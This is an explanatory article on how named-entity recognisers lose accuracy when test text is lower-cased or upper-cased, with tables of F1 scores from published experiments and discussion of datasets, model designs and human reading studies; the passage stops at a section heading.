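# Brittleness of named-entity recognition to changes in letter case, names and domain

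## What named-entity recognisers do and how they use capital letters

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of marking the names in a text and giving each one a type, such as person, location or organisation. Search tools, question-answering systems and programs that build databases of facts from documents use it as an early step. Recognisers mostly learn the task from sentences that people have tagged by hand, and in English they can use capital letters as an easy clue, because writers capitalise names. Edited news nearly always has these capitals, but tweets and speech transcripts often lack them. *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan, 2019) showed that scores can fall sharply when standard test sentences are put into lower case. Researchers call a system brittle when it loses much of its accuracy after a small change to its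 input that leaves the names in the text the same. How a recogniser comes to depend on capitals has a good deal to do with how it receives information about them, which has changed several times since 2003.

### The task and its score

Most recognisers treat NER as sequence labelling, which means giving every word of a sentence one tag. (Part-of-speech tagging, where the tags are noun, verb and so on, is the other familiar example.) A tag beginning with B marks the first word of a name, a tag beginning with I marks a later word of the same name, and O marks a word outside any name. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, use the example "Mark Watney visited Mars". Its tags, with PER for person and LOC for location, are:

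| Mark | Watney | visited | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC |

The split between B and I keeps two neighbouring names apart. It also limits which tags can follow each other. For example, I-PER can follow B-PER but never B-LOC. Some systems add tags for the last word of a name and for one-word names, but Lample and colleagues found no significant gain from doing so.

Recognisers are scored on whole names rather than individual tags. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, count a name as correct only if it matches the human annotation exactly. Precision is the percentage of the names a system marks that are correct, and recall is the percentage of the names in the text that it finds. For example, "Mark Watney visited Mars" and the paper's own "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad" contain five names in total. If a recogniser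 marks "Watney" (without "Mark") as a person, "Mars" and "Baghdad" as locations, and "U.N." as an organisation, three of its four answers are correct, so its precision is 75 per cent. It has found three of the five names, so its recall is 60 per cent. The partial match "Watney" lowers both scores because it counts as a wrong answer and "Mark Watney" counts as missed.

F1 combines the two figures in their harmonic mean:

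F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60) = 66.7

The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a difference of one is called a point. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A recogniser that marked only one name in ten, and always correctly, would have a precision of 100 and a recall of 10. Its F1 would be 18, while the ordinary average of the two would be 55. A system that marks almost no names therefore has an F1 near zero, even if the few it marks are correct.

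### Three datasets

The English part of CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories from 1996, which annotators at the University of Antwerp tagged by hand for a contest between research groups. The four entity types are person, organisation, location and "miscellaneous". The miscellaneous type includes both events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally and adjectives such as "Italian", and in English it is close to a catch-all for other capitalised terms.

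OntoNotes 5.0 is about five times larger and more varied, with newswire, magazines, broadcast news and conversation, telephone calls and web text. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) lists eighteen entity types for it. Countries and cities have a different type from mountains and rivers, works of art and laws each have their own type, and seven types cover dates, times, percentages, sums of money, quantities and two kinds of number. Many expressions of those seven types, such as "second" and "twenty miles", are not capitalised in ordinary English.

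WNUT17 comes from a 2017 workshop on noisy text written by internet users. Mayhew, Gupta and Roth (2020), in *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, note that its organisers wanted emerging entities, names that have only recently come into use, so its test set shares few names with its training set. The counts below also come from that paper, except for the number of OntoNotes types. A token is a word or a punctuation mark.

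| | CoNLL-2003 (English) | OntoNotes 5.0 | WNUT17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 203,621 | 1,088,503 | 62,730 |
| Names in training set | 23,499 | 81,829 | 1,975 |
| Test tokens | 46,435 | 152,728 | 23,394 |
| Names in test set | 5,648 | 11,257 | 1,079 |
| Entity types | 4 | 18 | 6 |

The Reuters stories in CoNLL-2003 are dense with names, with about one for every nine tokens of the training set, compared with one for every 32 in WNUT17. The datasets also differ in how they use capitals. WNUT17 has lines like "ThAnK gOd ItS fRiDaY !!". Capitalisation also varies in the Reuters text, which includes headlines such as "RUGBY UNION - CUTTITTA BACK FOR ITALY", so a recogniser that learns from CoNLL-2003 is trained on some names in full capitals.

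### The systems, and where case enters them

The linear conditional random field (CRF) is the oldest kind of system in the experiments. It works from a list of features that an engineer has written down, such as the word itself, its first and last letters, its part of speech, and whether it appears in a gazetteer, which is a list of known names. Training attaches a weight to each pairing of a feature with a tag, and the weights of a word's features add up to a score for each tag. Further scores cover pairs of neighbouring tags. In notation adapted from Lample and colleagues, a sentence X with the tag sequence y gets the total

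s(X, y) = Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) + Σ P(i, yᵢ)

where P(i, yᵢ) is the score of tag yᵢ for word i, and A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) is the score for one tag following another. The probability of a tag sequence is e raised to its total, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all possible sequences. The system outputs the sequence with the highest total. A strongly negative A for the step from B-LOC to I-PER is enough to keep that ungrammatical pair out.

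A linear CRF uses capitals through features that describe how a word is written. A common one is the word shape, which replaces each run of capitals with A, each run of small letters with a and each run of digits with 0, so that "Baghdad" and "Watney" both become Aa and "official" becomes a. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder report that twelve of the sixteen entries to the 2003 contest used orthographic features. In such a model, a developer can examine the dependence on case directly, by looking up the weight on the shape Aa or deleting the feature.

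The BiLSTM-CRF keeps the CRF as its final layer but learns its features instead of relying on ones designed by an engineer. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, pretrained on a large body of untagged text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. One long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the sentence from left to right, updating a summary at each word, and another does the same from right to left. The model uses both summaries at each word to compute the scores P that the CRF needs. Lample and colleagues also gave each word a second vector, which a small pair of LSTMs builds from its letters, to capture what the word looks like as well as where it tends to occur. On CoNLL-2003, the letter-based vectors raised the score by 0.74 points and the pretrained word vectors raised it by 7.31.

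Such a network can receive case information in more than one way, and Chiu and Nichols (2015), in *Named Entity Recognition with Bidirectional LSTM-CNNs*, tested several on a closely related design. They lower-cased every word before looking up its vector, so "London" and "london" shared an entry and the capital was lost at that point. One way to restore it was an extra input that labels each word as all capitals, initial capital, lower case or mixed. Another was a network over the letters, in which L and l have separate vectors. Without the letter network, the extra input raised F1 from 88.23 to 90.67 on CoNLL-2003 and from 82.72 to 86.19 on OntoNotes. With the letter network, it added less than 0.2 points on either, which suggests that the letter network had already picked up the capitals. The letter network also picks up prefixes and suffixes, so these figures do not show how much of its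 value comes from case. However, leaving out the capitalisation feature clearly does not remove case information from a system with a letter network.

Word vectors can also be cased, with separate entries for "London" and "london". The word2vec vectors that Google trained on 100 billion words of news are cased. The model designed by Lample and colleagues uses one shared vector for all words without an entry. If its vectors are cased, changing only the case of a known word can therefore turn it into an unknown one.

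*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which adds a pretrained language model to the BiLSTM-CRF. Half of the language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and the other half from the words after it, on a corpus of about 30 million sentences. Its internal states give each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence, so "Washington" gets one vector in "Washington resigned" and another in "they flew to Washington". The recogniser takes a weighted average of these states as additional input, which raised F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 90.15 to 92.22. ELMo's only input is characters, so a capital letter can affect its word's vector at every layer, as well as the vectors of neighbouring words.

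BERT replaces the LSTM with a transformer, a network in which the vector at each position draws on all the other positions at once. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained this network to fill in hidden words in 3.3 billion words of text from books and Wikipedia. To turn it into a named-entity recogniser, they added one output layer for the tags, without a CRF, and fine-tuned the whole network by continuing to train it on tagged sentences. BERT splits text into subword tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A frequent word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several, and the output layer predicts the word's tag from its first token.

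BERT comes in cased and uncased versions, and the choice between them affects any experiment on case. According to Google's release notes, the uncased version lowercases text before tokenisation, so "John Smith" becomes "john smith". The cased version keeps the capitals, and Google advises using it where case carries information, as in NER. In a cased vocabulary, "London" and "london" are different strings. Each may have its own entry, or the rarer form may be split into fragments, and the network has to learn from context that they are the same word. Keeping case also increases the number of tokens. Paik and von der Wense (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Uncased Tokenization for Clinical Notes*, found that uncased tokenisation needs about 4 per cent fewer tokens on general web text and 11 per cent fewer on hospital notes, where capitals are erratic.

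Large language models (LLMs) can do the task without any tags. The user writes an instruction, usually with a definition of each type and sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model repeats the sentence with the names marked: [Mark Watney PER] visited [Mars LOC]. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM on tagged sentences in this format. The output format has a large effect on scores. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models and got an average F1 of 93.59 on CoNLL-2003 with bracketed sentences, but only 61.62 when the models had to list each name with its exact character positions. The second average rose to 92.41 when the positions were ignored, so most of the names and types were right. A low score for an LLM may reflect the form of its answers more than its ability to find names.

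Paik and von der Wense note that GPT-style models typically use cased tokens, because people prefer to read text with proper capitals. The input to an LLM therefore keeps its capitals, much as the input to cased BERT does. Zhan and colleagues' instructions do not mention capitals, so any use the models made of capitals came from training.

### What counts as a good score

The scores below are for the standard test sets, with nothing altered.

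| System | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CRF | 89.2 | 81.7 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BiLSTM-CRF | 90.8 | 87.6 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 92.0 | 88.7 | Bodapati and colleagues |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.70 | 89.16 | Zhan and colleagues |
| BERT-MRC with Dice loss | 93.33 | 92.07 | Zhan and colleagues |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples | 90.91 | 82.20 | Zhan and colleagues |
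| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 93.85 | 91.28 | Zhan and colleagues |

In 2026, a good recogniser scores between 93 and 94 on CoNLL-2003 and 91 or 92 on OntoNotes. The best entry in the original CoNLL-2003 contest scored 88.76, so scores have risen by about five points in more than two decades. BERT-MRC, a 2020 model that treats the task as answering questions about a passage, still has the highest OntoNotes score in the comparison. Gaps of less than a point deserve little weight. Devlin and colleagues themselves reported 92.4 for the smaller BERT and 92.8 for the larger on CoNLL-2003, and they gave the model as much of the surrounding document as the data allowed. The LLMs that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned are small, with three to nine billion parameters, and the comparison includes neither the strongest commercial models of 2026 nor WNUT17.

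A score of 100 is not a realistic ceiling either, because CoNLL-2003 contains annotation errors, which other researchers have since corrected in a revised version, and some of its rules are hard to guess. For example, the annotators marked "Permian", in a sentence about Permian cash prices, as miscellaneous because it is used there as an adjective, but the fine-tuned Llama model marked it as a location. In 38 per cent of its errors, that model found the name correctly but gave it the wrong type.

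## Which changes to a text should leave its labels unchanged

To test a recogniser on altered text, researchers usually change the test sentences and keep the old human annotation as the answer key. This avoids re-tagging, but it only works if the old tags are still right for the new sentences. They usually are. For example, the last three words of "i live in new york city" are still one name without the capitals. In some sentences it is less clear whether the old tags still apply, so part of a fall in F1 may come from the answer key rather than the recogniser.

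### A definition

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the words of a sentence, y = (y₁, …, yₙ) its correct tags, and t an edit that turns x into a new sentence t(x). The edit is label-preserving for x if y is also the correct tag sequence for t(x). Lower-casing is the edit

t(x) = (lower(x₁), …, lower(xₙ))

Bodapati and colleagues treat both this edit and its upper-case counterpart as label-preserving, because each word still corresponds to the same entity. Edits that join or split words change n, so the tags must be adjusted to match. If "New York" becomes "NewYork", the tags B-LOC and I-LOC become a single B-LOC.

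The robustness of a recogniser f under the edit t is the score it keeps:

R(f, t) = F1 of the predictions f(t(x)) against the original tags y, over the whole test set

A recogniser's drop is its F1 on the unaltered test set minus R(f, t). A recogniser with a small drop can still be bad at finding names. For example, one that first lower-cases all its input has a drop of zero on a lower-cased test set, however few names it finds correctly.

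If an edit turns "US" into "us", the original tag is still correct in one sense, because the writer meant the country, but someone who sees only the new sentence may be unable to tell. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *Brittlebench*, a study of how small edits affect language models. They accept an edit only if the expected answer stays the same and the edit removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. A language model judged 100 examples of each edit on each benchmark. For the edits most likely to do damage (typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words), three experts also checked 35 examples of each edit on each benchmark. The edits preserved all the crucial information in 99.8 per cent of the judged cases.

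That figure does not apply to NER, because the benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems. NER relies partly on capital letters to identify names, whereas a missing capital seldom matters in a mathematics problem.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 edits for testing language models, writes that randomly flipped capitals leave a text with "identical meaning". Tran also had a language model judge whether the edits preserved the meaning of six sample texts. Layout changes passed every time and word-level edits passed 74 per cent of the time, but the group that includes case edits scored low. Because that group also includes dropped vowels and look-alike letters from other alphabets, and the sample was so small, the score is weak evidence about case alone.

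### Four things called perturbation

Researchers use "perturbation" loosely, for tests that differ in what they change and in how the tester picks the sentences.

| Test | Example, starting from "Mark Watney visited Mars" | Meaning | Tags | Source of the test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving edit | "mark watney visited mars" | same | same | one rule for every sentence |
| Entity switching | "Mark Watney visited Oslo" | different | same | names from a list |
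| Adversarial example | whichever allowed edit makes the model fail | same, if the search is careful | same, if the search is careful | a search against one model |
| Domain shift | no edit: a tweet about something else | unrelated | new human tags | a different kind of text |

Entity switching can change a sentence's meaning without changing its tags. Going to Oslo is a different event from going to Mars, but the last word is a location in both cases. A random swap may not always give a fair test sentence, since some names fit badly in their new context.

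Adversarial tests are scored differently from tests that apply one fixed edit. With a fixed edit, the score is the share of sentences the recogniser tags without any error after that edit. With an adversarial search, a sentence counts as right only if the recogniser tags it correctly after every allowed edit, so the score can never be higher than the worst single-edit score and is often far lower. For example, if each of ten possible typos breaks a different five of 100 correctly tagged sentences, any one typo leaves 95 correct, but a search that can choose among all ten leaves 50. Both scores are legitimate, but the first estimates performance when a given mistake turns up in ordinary text, and the second estimates what an opponent could achieve. Tran marks an edit as in scope if it keeps the meaning and a real user could have produced it, and describes TextAttack, a related tool, as built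 around the search for successful attacks.

Domain shift brings new sentences with new names, tagged separately, rather than applying a transformation t to an existing text, so a lower score may simply mean that the new text is harder. A domain shift can still include changes in case. Bodapati and colleagues took a BiLSTM-CRF trained on CoNLL-2003 and ran it on tweets. It missed the location in "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT", although "Ohio" occurs fifteen times in its training data. Versions of the same model that ignored case, or that were also trained on upper-case and lower-case copies of the data, found it. This suggests that the capitals caused this error, rather than the subject or the slang.

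### Words that need their capitals

Lower-casing can make different strings identical, as when "US" becomes "us". If two sentences differ only in case but have different correct tags, lower-casing removes the only difference between them, so no person or model can tag both correctly.

Such pairs are easy to construct. In lower case, "The tariffs hurt us exporters" could be about American exporters or the speaker's own trade. "Apple prices rose again" could be about phones or fruit, and it is ambiguous even in perfectly edited text because the first word of a sentence is capitalized anyway. In "Will may resign", Will is the person who might resign, and the tags are B-PER O O. "Will May resign" is a question about somebody called May, and the tags are O B-PER O. In lower case, only a question mark could distinguish the two. Upper-casing creates the same ambiguity, since "US" in a headline in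 full capitals could be the country or the pronoun.

Neighbouring words usually make the meaning of a lower-cased word clear, as in "the us government", "apple shares fell" and "she told us". In the phrase "in may", the second word is clearly the month. OntoNotes labels it as a date, but CoNLL-2003 does not count dates as entities, so the choice of entity types also determines which confusions count. Lower-casing removes information a person would need when the name is also made of ordinary words, the context fits both readings and the reader does not already know the name. Bodapati and colleagues found a tweet that comes close to meeting these conditions, "Someone come with me to Raging Waters on Monday". Their case-blind recogniser missed the location. A person who had never heard of the place might also hesitate over "raging waters", although "on monday" makes an outing the more likely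 reading.

Research on truecasing, which means predicting the right capitals for a text that lacks them, gives indirect evidence of how common these cases are. Lita, Ittycheriah and colleagues (2003), in *tRuEcasIng*, built a statistical system that did this with about 98 per cent accuracy on news articles, so a lower-cased news story evidently still contains most of the information about its own capitals. However, most words in a news story are in lower case to begin with and are easy to get right, so the errors probably fall more heavily on names than the overall figure suggests.

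German writers capitalise every noun, so a capital does not distinguish the common surname "Koch" from the word for a cook. Lower-casing still lowered scores more in German than in English when Bodapati and colleagues trained and tested BiLSTM-CRFs entirely on lower-cased text. F1 was 9.7 points below the ordinary cased result in German and 5.1 points below it in English. German capitals are apparently still useful for finding names, perhaps because they rule out verbs and adjectives. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due entirely to the languages.

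Some text never had reliable capitals. *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* (2019) mentions tweets, speech transcripts and the output of machine translation, which traditionally has no case. In speech, "us" and "US" sound different, so a listener can tell them apart. The distinction disappears only when a program transcribes both as "us".

The same paper's ideal is a model that performs equally well on cased and uncased text. This is a sensible practical aim, but it is slightly too strict if taken literally. If lowercasing made two names in every hundred undecidable, even a perfect reader could lose up to two points of recall against the original tags.

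### What is known about human readers

Bodapati and colleagues describe text without correct capitals as "perfectly legible for human readers", with only a minor effect on reading speed, and call recognisers surprisingly brittle by contrast. The four studies they cite for this are about seeing and reading words, and none had people mark names.

In *The Time It Takes to See and Name Objects* (1886), Cattell timed people reading aloud as fast as they could. He read capital and small letters at the same rate, and eleven other people confirmed the results. The letters in this comparison did not form words. For connected text, he read a passage from Swift, but the paper reports no trial of that passage without its capitals.

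*The Science of Word Recognition* (Larson, 2005) describes a 1975 experiment in which Rayner tracked readers' eye movements. People read a sentence such as "The old captain put the chart on the…", in which a different string at first stood in place of "chart". The computer swapped in the right word while their eyes were jumping towards it, when they could not see the change. They looked at the word for 210 milliseconds when it had been there all along, 240 when the earlier string was "chovt", which shares its outline and some letters, and 300 when it was "ebovf", which shares only the outline. According to Larson, an earlier string of "CHART" worked as well as "chart". If so, readers carry the identity of letters, regardless of case, from one glance to the next. This is good evidence that people recognise a word in either case, but "chart" means the same thing in both, so the result does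 not show how people read words whose meaning changes with case.

The studies of reading speed mostly compare full capitals with ordinary text, and their estimates vary a good deal. In *Effects of Letter Case on Processing Sequences of Written Words*, Fournet, Mirault and colleagues (2022) report that early work by Tinker and Paterson found an advantage of close to 14 per cent for lower case. They suspect the typefaces inflated this figure, because the capitals took up more space on the line. Larson gives 5 to 10 per cent for other experiments. The fourth citation, a 2007 paper by Arditi and Cho, concerns letter case and legibility for people with normal and low vision.

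In one of their own experiments, Fournet and colleagues asked eighty French speakers to decide whether five-word strings were grammatical sentences. Capitals slowed them by about 3 per cent but made no reliable difference to their errors. In another experiment, a string appeared for a fifth of a second and people had to type one word from it. When the string was a sentence, they got 85.8 per cent of the words right in lower case and 82.1 per cent in capitals. The "lower-case" sentences began with a capital, as in "The boy likes his bike", so this condition was closer to normal print than to the lower-cased test sets in NER. *Effects of alternating letter case on processing sequences of written words*, a related paper by Fournet, Mirault and colleagues, found that people were slower to make decisions about grammatical sentences when the case switched from one word to the next than when it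 was uniform.

People read text in unusual case only somewhat more slowly, but they may not be able to label it as well as text in ordinary case. Someone can read "someone come with me to raging waters on monday" aloud fluently and still not know that "raging waters" is the name of a place.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people tagged the same English sentences with and without capitals, although researchers have asked people to guess the type of a name from its context. The closest evidence comes from annotation projects in other languages. *Universal NER* (2023), a multilingual dataset, reports that the lack of capital letters in Chinese made names harder and slower to identify than in the other languages, and may have led to more annotation errors. The project did not test this with a controlled comparison, and Chinese also lacks spaces between words, which could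 make the boundaries of names harder to find.

*Building Low-Resource NER Models Using Non-Speaker Annotation* (2020) studied people tagging languages they did not speak. In Indonesian and Russian, over 90 per cent of the words they tagged had capitals, but this alone does not prove that they relied on capitals, since, according to the paper, a similar rate would be expected in English. The stronger evidence comes from languages without capitals, where the annotators mostly tagged places and other names they could recognise by sound, and found a narrower range of entities than fluent speakers did. These annotators could not follow the sentences, so their results are a poor guide to how a fluent reader would manage, but they suggest that people, too, rely on surface clues when they cannot use the context.

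A simple, direct test would give one group of annotators the cased sentences and another group the lower-cased ones, and score both against the original tags. Until somebody does this, the best available benchmark is a recogniser trained on lower-cased text. Bodapati and colleagues trained a BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo this way, and it scored 89.1 on lower-cased CoNLL-2003, compared with 92.0 for the ordinary version on cased text. Part of that 89.1 may come from names that also appeared in the training data. Even so, the lower-cased sentences contain enough information for a score near 89, so missing information cannot be the main reason when a recogniser scores far below that on the same sentences.

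## How far scores fall when the capitals are removed

In the late 1990s, engineers began running recognisers on text without ordinary capitals. F1 fell by only a few points because they retrained their systems on text in the same format as the test. In 2019, two teams of researchers took recognisers trained on ordinary edited text and changed the case of the test sentences without retraining. Some scores fell by 80 or 90 points. The early results show roughly how much information the capitals carry. The later drops also include the effect of the mismatch between training and test text, which was far larger than the effect of losing that information.

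### Speech and upper-case text, 1998 to 2002

Speech recognisers in the late 1990s produced text in all capitals with almost no punctuation. Kubala, Schwartz and colleagues studied how to find names in speech in *Named Entity Extraction from Speech* (1998), presented at a broadcast news workshop held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *An Algorithm that Learns What's in a Name* (Bikel, Schwartz and Weischedel, 1999) describes IdentiFinder, a name recogniser that learns from tagged text how often one word follows another inside each type of name and outside names. Its developers adapted it to a new format by automatically converting the training text and retraining the system.

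On thirty Wall Street Journal articles, IdentiFinder scored 94.9 with ordinary capitals, 93.6 in full capitals, and 90.7 in speech-transcript format, which also lacks punctuation and spells out numbers. The best hand-written rule systems scored 96.4, 89 and 74 on the same three versions. The 74 somewhat understates what rules could achieve, because nobody had adapted them to the speech format, and Bikel and colleagues thought a month's work would have added about ten points.

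In a follow-up, *Named Entity Extraction from Noisy Input* (2000), Miller, Boisen and colleagues separated the effect of capitals from that of punctuation. They used broadcast transcripts typed by people, to avoid speech-recognition errors, and trained IdentiFinder on about 640,000 words in each format. IdentiFinder scored 92.4 with both capitals and punctuation, 91.0 without punctuation, 90.1 without capitals, and 89.0 without either.

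In *Teaching a Weaker Classifier* (2002), Chieu and Ng built one recogniser for ordinary text and another, without the features that depend on case, for text in full capitals. The table compares their results with IdentiFinder's on MUC-6 and MUC-7, which are test sets from name-finding contests of the 1990s. The thirty newspaper articles above are the MUC-6 set.

| Recogniser and test set | Ordinary text | Full capitals | Loss |
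|---|---|---|---|
| IdentiFinder, MUC-6 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 1.3 |
| IdentiFinder, broadcast transcripts | 92.4 | 90.1 | 2.3 |
| Chieu and Ng, MUC-6 | 93.27 | 87.97 | 5.3 |
| Chieu and Ng, MUC-7 | 87.24 | 79.86 | 7.4 |

The amount of training text may explain why the losses differ so much on MUC-6. IdentiFinder was trained on 650,000 words, and Chieu and Ng's system on about 160,000. Chieu and Ng point out that when there is little training data, many names in the test do not appear in it, and capitals help most with such unseen words. They also thought that people would find upper-case text harder to annotate, but they did not test this.

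### The experiments of 2019

In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth changed the case of the data without changing the design of the systems. Their recogniser, a BiLSTM-CRF trained on CoNLL-2003, represented each word with three vectors joined together: one from ELMo, one built from the word's letters, and one from GloVe, a published set of pretrained word vectors. They used a lower-case version of GloVe, so lower-casing a sentence changed only the other two vectors. They expected some mismatch with ELMo, which had learned from text with capitals. They ran the recogniser on the CoNLL-2003 test set as published and again in lower case.

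They did the same with a part-of-speech tagger of similar design, which they trained and tested on the Penn Treebank, a collection of tagged Wall Street Journal articles. They scored it by accuracy, the percentage of words it tagged correctly.

Bodapati and colleagues at Amazon covered more systems and more languages. They trained a linear CRF from Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, a BiLSTM-CRF of the kind Lample and colleagues designed, and a BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo, using the settings from the original papers. They tested each system on the original sentences, on lower-case versions, and on versions in full capitals. They tested all three systems in English, on CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes, and also tested the linear CRF and the plain BiLSTM-CRF in Spanish, Dutch and German. Both teams also tried remedies, mostly altering the training text, but the scores below are for systems trained on ordinary text.

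In the first study, the recogniser's F1 fell from 92.45 to 34.46 when the capitals went. The part-of-speech tagger's accuracy fell only from 97.85 to 88.66. Bodapati and colleagues got these F1 scores:

| Dataset | System | Original | Lower case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 English | Linear CRF | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 |
| | BiLSTM-CRF | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 |
| | With ELMo | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 |
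| OntoNotes 5.0 English | Linear CRF | 81.7 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| | BiLSTM-CRF | 87.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| | With ELMo | 88.7 | 66.6 | 48.9 |
| CoNLL-2002 Spanish | Linear CRF | 80.7 | 1.1 | 22.1 |
| | BiLSTM-CRF | 85.4 | 1.0 | 26.8 |
| CoNLL-2002 Dutch | Linear CRF | 79.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| | BiLSTM-CRF | 87.3 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| CoNLL-2003 German | Linear CRF | 68.4 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| | BiLSTM-CRF | 79.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

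The BiLSTM-CRF scored an F1 of 0.4 out of 100 on lower-cased English CoNLL-2003. If every name it marked was correct, it found about eleven of the 5,648 names.

Two ELMo systems built by separate teams scored almost the same on lower-cased CoNLL-2003, at 34.46 and 34.8. When each team instead trained an ELMo system on lower-cased text, it scored about 89. Of the 58 points lost in the first study, about three are therefore due to the information that capitals carry, which is similar to the early systems' losses. The other 55 are due to training on text with capitals and testing on text without them.

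The BiLSTM-CRF beat the linear CRF on all five original test sets but scored lower on four of the five when they were lower-cased. Bodapati and colleagues suggest that the linear CRF held up better because it has less capacity to fit the details of its training data. The English CoNLL scores support this, but on OntoNotes and in Spanish the two systems fell to nearly the same level. Bodapati and colleagues also attribute ELMo's advantage to its pretraining on untagged text. The scores support this explanation better, because ELMo beat the plain BiLSTM-CRF by about 30 points on both lower-cased English sets.

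### How one small letter can outweigh the context

A short calculation shows why a recogniser might miss a name that its context makes fairly obvious. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that one word in six belongs to a name, so the odds that a given word does are 1 to 5 before the recogniser looks at it. (The Reuters stories have one name for every nine tokens, and many names are longer than one word, so this is not far-fetched.) Suppose too that the surrounding words, perhaps "flew to" on the left and "on Monday" on the right, are ten times as common around a name word as around any other word. The odds become

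1/5 × 10 = 2, or 2 to 1 in favour of a name

which is a probability of 67 per cent. Now let 95 per cent of name words and 5 per cent of other words have a capital in the training text. If the word has a capital, its odds are

2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38

and the probability rises to 97 per cent. If it has a small letter, they are

2 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.105

and the probability is just under 10 per cent.

In a text all in lower case, a word's small first letter is no evidence of whether it is a name, since every word has one. The right factor is then 1, and the probability should stay at 67 per cent. The recogniser wrongly applies the factor of 1/19 that was correct for its training text, so the context would have to favour a name by 95 to 1 to bring the odds to even.

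The example also suggests why some scores fell almost to zero rather than partway. A recogniser outputs the most probable tag for each word, so if a thousand words each have a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a name, it marks none of them, even though about a hundred probably do.

A linear CRF works much like this, because adding weights is equivalent to multiplying odds. A neural network doesn't have to treat case and context as separate evidence, so it could in principle learn to ignore case when a sentence has no capitals. But edited news contains very few such sentences, so training on it does little to teach the network this exception.

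### Why part-of-speech tagging suffered less

Part of the difference between part-of-speech tagging and NER comes from how researchers score them. Tagging accuracy counts every word, and most words in a news story, such as "of", "said" and "prices", have no capital to lose. F1 for NER counts only names. If lower-casing a 100-word text made a system fail on the text's ten proper nouns and on nothing else, a previously perfect part-of-speech tagger would have an accuracy of 90%, while a recogniser would have an F1 of zero.

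The tagger got 2.15 per cent of words wrong with capitals and 11.34 per cent wrong without them, more than five times as many. When the researchers trained the same tagger on lower-cased text, its accuracy on lower-cased text was 97.45 per cent, so here too nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the mismatch between training and test text.

Named-entity recognition also depends more on capitals than part-of-speech tagging does. In the Penn Treebank, capitals chiefly help a tagger tell proper nouns from common nouns. It can identify verbs, prepositions and articles by their endings, their position, or the word itself, as with "the". A recogniser has to find exactly the words that capitals mark. It also gets no credit for a partial match, whereas a tagger that labels "new" as an adjective in "new york" still gets credit for "york".

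If this account is right, most of the tagger's new errors should be on proper nouns. *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* gives no breakdown by tag that would confirm it.

### Lower case against upper case

Full capitals hurt all three systems less than lower case did on English CoNLL-2003, but more on OntoNotes. The BiLSTM-CRF lost 90 points in lower case and 39 in upper case on CoNLL-2003, compared with 49 in lower case and 72 in upper case on OntoNotes.

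Capitals have a milder effect on CoNLL-2003, probably because its training text includes upper-case headlines, as well as bylines and sports tables with some words in full capitals. One line reads "League games on Thursday ( home team in CAPS )" and goes on to list Hartford in ordinary type and BOSTON in capitals. Recognisers trained on this text can still fail on capitals, as the BiLSTM-CRF that missed the state in the tweet "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT" was trained on the same dataset.

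OntoNotes has fewer oddities of this kind. Mayhew and colleagues measured the difference in 2020 by training a truecaser on Wikipedia and using it to restore the capitals in each dataset. Its F1 on individual letters was 79.9 for OntoNotes, 64.3 for CoNLL-2003 and 47.0 for WNUT17, so OntoNotes follows the usual conventions most closely. A recogniser trained on it would have few sentences written entirely in capitals to learn from.

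Upper-casing also alters more of the sentence than lower-casing does. Lower-casing changes the names but leaves most other words alone, so the clues around a name survive, whereas upper-casing also turns "flew to" into "FLEW TO". In ordinary text, a word in full capitals is quite often an organisation, such as NATO or IBM, so a recogniser may start marking ordinary upper-cased words as names. That would lower its precision, while lower-casing should mainly lower recall. Bodapati and colleagues report only F1, which combines precision and recall, so their scores cannot show which of them fell.

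The entity types probably matter too. The four types in CoNLL-2003 consist mainly of capitalised words, but many of the dates, amounts and numbers in OntoNotes, such as "twenty miles", have no capitals. If these made up a quarter of all entities, a system that marked every one correctly and found nothing else would have a precision of 100, a recall of 25 and an F1 of 40. The linear CRF and the BiLSTM-CRF scored 37.4 and 38.9. Scores for each entity type would show whether this is what happened, but nobody seems to have published them for this experiment. In full capitals, "twenty miles" changes as well, and only expressions written in figures, such as "1996", stay the same.

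The other languages partly follow the CoNLL pattern. In Spanish, both systems scored more than 20 points higher in full capitals than in lower case. In Dutch and German, the BiLSTM-CRF did somewhat better in capitals than in lower case, while the linear CRF did equally badly in both.

### Very different results on the same test

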